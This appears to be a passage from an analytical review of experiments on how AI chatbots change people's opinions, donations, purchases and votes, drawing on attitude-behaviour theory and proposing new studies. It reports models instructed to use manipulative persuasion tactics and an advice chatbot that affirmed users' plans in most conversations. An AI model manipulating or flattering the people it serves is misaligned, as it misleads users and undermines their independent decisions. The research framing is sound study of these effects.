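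The behavioural results therefore show whether a conversation made people readier to act on their opinion, whatever that opinion was. Suppose ten people switch from one supplement to the other and then all buy the new one, when they would otherwise have bought the old one. Their beliefs and their purchases have both changed completely, but the number of purchases is the same. (The paper's summary of its measures describes the petition as aligned with the model's goal, which was true only for people who ended up agreeing with the model.)

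The same problem affects the supplement task, where instructions to manipulate seemed to affect opinions but not purchases. When the model had those instructions, 55% of people who first disagreed changed sides, compared with 41% when it only had a side to argue for. The share who paid for a trial was nearly the same, at 11% and 10%, but the manipulative version may still have changed which supplement people paid for.

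The effects are also hard to compare with those in the petition experiments. Akbulut and colleagues measured what a conversation adds to reading one-sided arguments, while the control group in the petition experiments heard no arguments. The increase in signing of 6 or 7 points that Akbulut and colleagues found could therefore be compatible with the increase of 12.8 or 19.7 points in the petition experiments.

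In the policy experiments, the model used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies when instructed to and 9% when not. But the two versions didn't differ significantly in their effects on beliefs or behaviour. Effects on signing similarly varied little across persuasion strategies.

In the policy and supplement tasks, people in India were more willing to make commitments than people in the other two countries, although their beliefs strengthened less often. But these figures combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they don't show that the AI had a greater effect on people in India.

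### Advice that people liked but didn't visibly follow

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested advice instead of persuasion. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The experiment concerns reliance because participants, unlike the people who signed petitions, had a decision to make and an adviser to consult.

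On 7-point scales, participants rated the AI 5.6 for trustworthiness and the human advisers 4.4. They rated the AI's advice 5.0 for how convincing it was and the humans' advice 3.5. They also said the AI had changed their minds slightly more than the humans had.

Their donations didn't show this preference:

| | Average donation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Advice from the AI | £25.80 (£21.90 to £29.70) |
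| Advice from a person | £28.30 (£24.50 to £32.20) |
| No advice | £30.40 (£26.20 to £34.50) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. This was still true when the comparison between the two kinds of adviser was adjusted for what people had planned to give before the conversation.

The paper's full title says that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which is too strong. Average donations with AI advice and with no advice differed by £4.60, with a standard error of about £2.90. The experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about £8 or more, which is over a quarter of the average donation without advice. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were only 2.4 times as likely if AI advice had no effect as under the alternative the researchers specified. They describe this as weak evidence. The evidence that AI and human advisers had the same effect was somewhat stronger,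 with a ratio of 5.2.

The AI also gave people little advice to follow. It suggested an amount in 64% of conversations, and its average suggestion was £36.70, nearly the same as the human advisers' £35.90. If everyone who received a suggestion had planned to give £30.40, the average without advice, and moved 30% of the way towards £36.70, they would each have given about £1.90 more. Averaged over everyone who talked to the AI, the increase would have been about £1.20, far too small for this experiment to detect.

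The AI also affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged it. When an adviser endorses what someone already plans to do, they make the same donation whether they follow the advice or ignore it.

The users may have influenced the AI more than it influenced them. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with people who had their own plans, it suggested giving little more than a third of that. The chatbots that debated users in Jiang and colleagues' experiment also moved towards the user's position.

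This experiment therefore shows that people can think highly of an adviser without changing what they do. It doesn't show that opinions changed while behaviour stayed the same, because the researchers didn't ask participants before and after the conversation what they thought of the charity or how much people should give. People may find advice convincing just because it agrees with what they already planned to do.

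The assistants' instructions may explain the contrast with the petition experiments. Maier and colleagues told their model only that a user would ask for advice about a donation, while the petition assistants were told to get people to sign. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI was also told to seek donations. To test this explanation, researchers could repeat the lottery experiment with three AI advisers: one with no goal, one that recommends £20 to everyone, and one that recommends £80 to everyone. The difference in donations between the last two groups would show how far people follow an AI's advice when it doesn't just adapt to their plans.

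## Why would opinions and reliance respond differently?

Some of the differences between changed opinions and changed decisions are probably chance, but others could be real for at least four reasons. A change of opinion may be too small to change a decision. People may decide in advance how far to follow AI, whatever a particular answer says. They may go along with an assistant without agreeing with it. And the facts that change some people's minds may not help people who already agree and only need a prompt to act. More than one of these explanations can be true, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence against the others.

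### The point at which a decision flips

More than fifty years ago, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that people act on an attitude once it is strong enough to overcome the difficulty of acting. Kaiser and Wilson (2019) build on this idea in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*. They count the money, time and effort an action takes as part of its difficulty, along with the discomfort of breaking a social norm. An environmentalist who says in a survey that she cares about the climate may recycle her cardboard but keep her car. On this view she is being consistent, because her attitude is strong enough to make her recycle but too weak to make her give up the car.

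In Campbell's original version, the threshold is exact, so anyone who gives up a car will also do everything easier. Kaiser and Wilson consider this unrealistic. They use the Rasch model, in which attitude and cost together determine the probability p that someone acts:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = attitude − cost

In this model, a person whose attitude equals the difficulty of an action has a 50% chance of taking it. If a conversation strengthens their attitude by one unit, the chance rises to 73%. For someone whose attitude was three units below the difficulty, the same change raises the chance only from 5% to 12%. The same change of opinion can therefore have a large effect on an easy action and a small effect on a hard one. This would fit the petition experiments, where the assistants had large effects on signing but small effects on how much of their own money people gave.

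Kaiser, Kibbe and Hentschke (2021), in *Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude*, argue that the difficulty of a behaviour may partly explain why people don't act on the attitudes they profess. But researchers disagree about how difficulty affects the link between attitudes and behaviour. Kaiser and Schultz (2009), in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, compare three models in which, as the behaviour gets harder, the link gets stronger, gets weaker, or follows a curve.

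Critics of Campbell's idea, and at first Campbell himself, worried that it was circular. If researchers infer a strong attitude from the fact that someone gave up her car, they can't then use that attitude to explain why she did it. Kaiser and Wilson address this by measuring the attitude with one set of responses and using it to predict a different set. They tested this on the 1984 American presidential election, using 44 judgments and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale to predict how people later said they had voted. Guessing "Reagan" every time would have been right for 58% of voters, while predictions from the attitude measure were right for 87%. So opinions can predict a vote very well when the questions are about the options on the ballot.

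### The threshold in the flood-budget data

Yazan and colleagues suggest that in the flood-budget experiment, a shift of a few points in people's confidence in the experts may have been too small to change a yes-or-no decision. We can roughly test this with their published averages if we assume that confidence ratings follow a bell curve. Their paper doesn't include this calculation.

Before the conversation, average confidence was 67.3, with a standard deviation of 18.1, and 28.5% of participants rejected the budget. If these were the people with the least confidence in the experts, the cut-off was 0.57 standard deviations below the average:

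threshold = 67.3 − 0.57 × 18.1 = 57

After the conversation, average confidence was 60.2 and the standard deviation was 23.4. If the threshold hadn't moved, its new distance from the average would be:

(57 − 60.2) / 23.4 = −0.137 standard deviations

About 45% of a bell curve lies below that point, so about 45% of participants should have rejected the budget, but 67% did. Lower confidence in the experts therefore doesn't explain all the switching. Another 22% of participants, about 90 people, rejected the budget even though their confidence in the experts was still above the threshold.

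Given the sampling error in the original 28.5%, the prediction could be anywhere from about 40% to 48%, still far from 67%. Replacing the exact threshold with a looser link between confidence and votes widens the gap. For example, if other influences on the vote varied as much as confidence did before the conversation, the prediction would fall to about 40%.

Repeating the calculation for each assistant shows what the threshold can explain. The table also includes a threshold of about 70, because that would match the overall rejection rate after the conversation.

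| Assistant | Predicted to reject, threshold 57 | Predicted to reject, threshold 70 | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 53% | 72% | 71% |
| Neutral, tailored | 40% | 62% | 66% |
| Warm, not tailored | 39% | 64% | 65% |
| Warm, tailored | 44% | 67% | 65% |

With the higher threshold, every prediction is within 4 points of the actual figure, and each actual figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. The differences in confidence between the groups were too small to produce clearly different votes, so the similar votes across the four assistants don't need a special explanation. It is still unclear why rejections rose so much with all four.

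Moving the threshold to 70 to solve the puzzle would be the circular reasoning that worried Campbell, unless there were separate evidence that rejecting the budget had become easier. Rejecting it may have become easier because the researchers had instructed the assistant to end its answers by encouraging participants to re-evaluate the budget. People may find it less awkward to overrule experts once someone else has questioned them.

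### What could fill the gap

Participants may have changed their minds about the budget itself, which nobody asked them to rate. A vote can depend on two opinions. In the election data, attitudes toward Reagan and Mondale were only moderately related (a correlation of −.44), and some people voted for Reagan mainly because they liked him, while others did so mainly because they disliked Mondale. Similarly, a participant might reject the flood budget because she doubts the experts, or because she trusts them but would rather spend the money on schools.

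If opinions of the budget explain the whole result, they must have changed a lot. Raising rejections from 28.5% to 67% requires a shift of about one standard deviation in whatever decides the vote, while average confidence in the experts fell by only about 0.4 standard deviations. People could have changed their opinions of the budget that much, because they had formed them only a few minutes earlier and the city was invented.

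Asking the question twice probably explains a little of the gap. If asking twice made 9.5% of people on each side change their vote, it moved about 28 people towards rejection and 11 towards approval. That is a net shift of 17 people towards rejection, or 4 of the 22 points.

The rest could come from deference, if people took the assistant's evident disapproval of the budget as a reason to reject it, or from compliance, if they rejected it because they thought they were expected to. The published results can't show how much each contributed.

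### A standing policy towards AI

Few people have time to judge every answer on its merits. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues cite a finding by Joko and colleagues (2025) that 88% of the statements in information-seeking conversations contained claims worth checking. A sensible response is to adopt a rule, such as following a chatbot on recipes but never on medicine. Carla follows a rule like this when she orders the boiler repair because the assistant has been right before.

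Someone with such a policy can follow advice without changing their mind about the issue, and will probably do so whether or not the assistant adds an emoji. This could explain why people switched at similar rates with all four flood-budget assistants. It also fits the finding that some people check every answer and others check none. If experience shapes the policy, the assistant's track record should matter when people can see it, as it did when researchers told participants the correct answers.

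However, the account explains checking better than it explains following advice, because people were much less consistent in whether they agreed with the chatbot than in whether they checked it. Warmth also made people more likely to accept wrong answers, which shouldn't happen if they had already decided how far to trust the chatbot.

Other results suggest that an answer's content and wording can both affect reliance. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) in which explanations that matched users' own decision criteria made users agree with the AI more often in two of three tasks. They also cite Basoah and colleagues (2025), who found that people relied less on language models that imitated the dialect of their social group. A person's policy might include conditions that cover these effects, such as "follow it if the reasons match what I care about".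 But a policy with enough conditions is hard to distinguish from judging each answer on its merits.

### Going along without agreeing

In the 1950s, social psychologists asked whether people who gave in to others had changed their minds. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) distinguish two kinds of influence. People under informational influence accept what others say as evidence about reality, while those under normative influence conform to what others expect of them and may say things they don't believe.

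Carla's deference is informational because she treats the assistant's recommendation as evidence that a repair is the better choice. If she ordered the repair only to avoid seeming difficult, that would be compliance.

Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 students to pick which of three lines matched another line in length. The right answer was easy to see, but on 24 of 36 trials the student learned that three other people had all given the same wrong answer. Students who answered aloud, face to face with the others, copied the wrong answer 7.1 times on average. Students who sat behind partitions and pressed a button copied it 5.9 times. In another version, also with partitions, the researchers offered theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors. These students copied the wrong answer 12.5 times, although each error hurt their group's chances, and 7 of the 15 mentioned, without being asked,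 that they felt an obligation to the others.

Privacy therefore reduced conformity only slightly. But some students behind the partitions hadn't realized that the others couldn't identify their answers, so full anonymity might have had a larger effect.

*Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) divides social influence into three processes. In compliance, people agree outwardly but not privately. In identification, they accept a view because of their relationship with the person or group that holds it. In internalization, they accept it because it fits their own beliefs and values. Kelman wanted to predict when influence would last and when it would be superficial and temporary. He wrote that researchers can't make meaningful predictions about people's later actions without knowing how deep a change of attitude goes.

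Compliance could explain why so many people voted against the flood budget while remaining fairly confident in the experts. They lost nothing by voting that way, and the assistant kept encouraging them to reconsider. But people who wanted to please the assistant or the researchers could also have lowered their confidence ratings, and with two of the assistants the average rating fell by only about 4 points. Agreeable people, who seem most likely to comply, switched less often than others, although they may have been complying with the experts instead.

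The line experiment gives another reason for doubt. When students wrote down their own answer before learning the others' answers, they copied only 1.4 to 2.5 wrong answers on average. Participants in the flood-budget experiment also recorded a vote before interacting with the assistant, yet 57% of those who had approved the budget reversed their vote. The comparison isn't exact, because the students could see that their own answer was right, while nobody could be sure about the budget.

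### Convincing some people and mobilizing others

Changing someone's opinion may also require different things from getting them to act. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025) proposes that people are more likely to infer what to do from a belief when they have a behavioural goal, rather than just wanting information, and when the belief is close to the action. For example, the belief that one more signature would help is closer to signing a petition than the belief that facial recognition leads to wrongful arrests.

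This could explain why, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, facts about the issue did better at raising support than at getting signatures. Most of the increase in signing came from existing supporters. Telling people what one person's action achieves got more signatures than giving them facts about the issue, as the theory predicts, but that difference could be due to chance.

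The division isn't strict, since even the facts about the issue got many people to sign. It also explains little about the flood-budget experiment, where the decision took one click and needed no planning. The people who followed the assistant there had first voted the other way, so they weren't existing supporters who only needed a prompt.

A single threshold could also produce this division, if facts strengthen an attitude and a plan lowers the cost of acting on it.

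### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Researchers could test the threshold account by running a flood-budget experiment with a control group and randomly assigning people different budgets, from half of what the experts recommended to the full amount. Each person would rate and vote on the same budget before and after the conversation. If thresholds explain the results, people who give a budget the same rating should vote the same way whether or not they have talked to an assistant. The assistant should also change the most votes at the budget sizes where opinion is most evenly divided. If people reject budgets they still rate as sensible, a threshold alone doesn't explain their votes.

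To test the standing-policy explanation, researchers could first have participants answer ten practice questions with the assistant and see the correct answers. The assistant would be right on nine questions for half the participants and on five for the rest. It would then argue against the budget with either strong or weak arguments. If people have a policy of following reliable assistants, the assistant's record should change their votes much more than the quality of its arguments does. A good record might also make the arguments more believable, so the important comparison is between people who rate the budget equally after the conversation. Among them, those who saw the better record should still vote against the budget more often.

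Testing for compliance requires a private vote. Half of the participants could vote on the page where they had talked to the assistant, knowing that the researchers would read their vote alongside the conversation. The others would vote in a separate survey that records only totals, and answer a question confirming that they understood this. If 57% of the initial approvers switched in public and 47% in private, the researchers would need about 390 approvers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People who switch out of deference should also do so in private, because Carla would order the repair whether or not anyone was watching.

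The petition experiments offer the best setting for testing whether changing opinions and prompting action require different kinds of help, or whether people act once their support passes a single threshold. Researchers could recruit people who already support a petition but are not quite willing to sign it, and randomly give them new facts, help with planning, both or neither. Under the threshold account, facts that strengthen support should also increase signatures, because these people are already close to signing. If the facts raise support but not signatures, while planning does the reverse, the two kinds of help probably work in different ways. Repeating the test with a one-click petition would show whether planning helps only by making it easier to sign.
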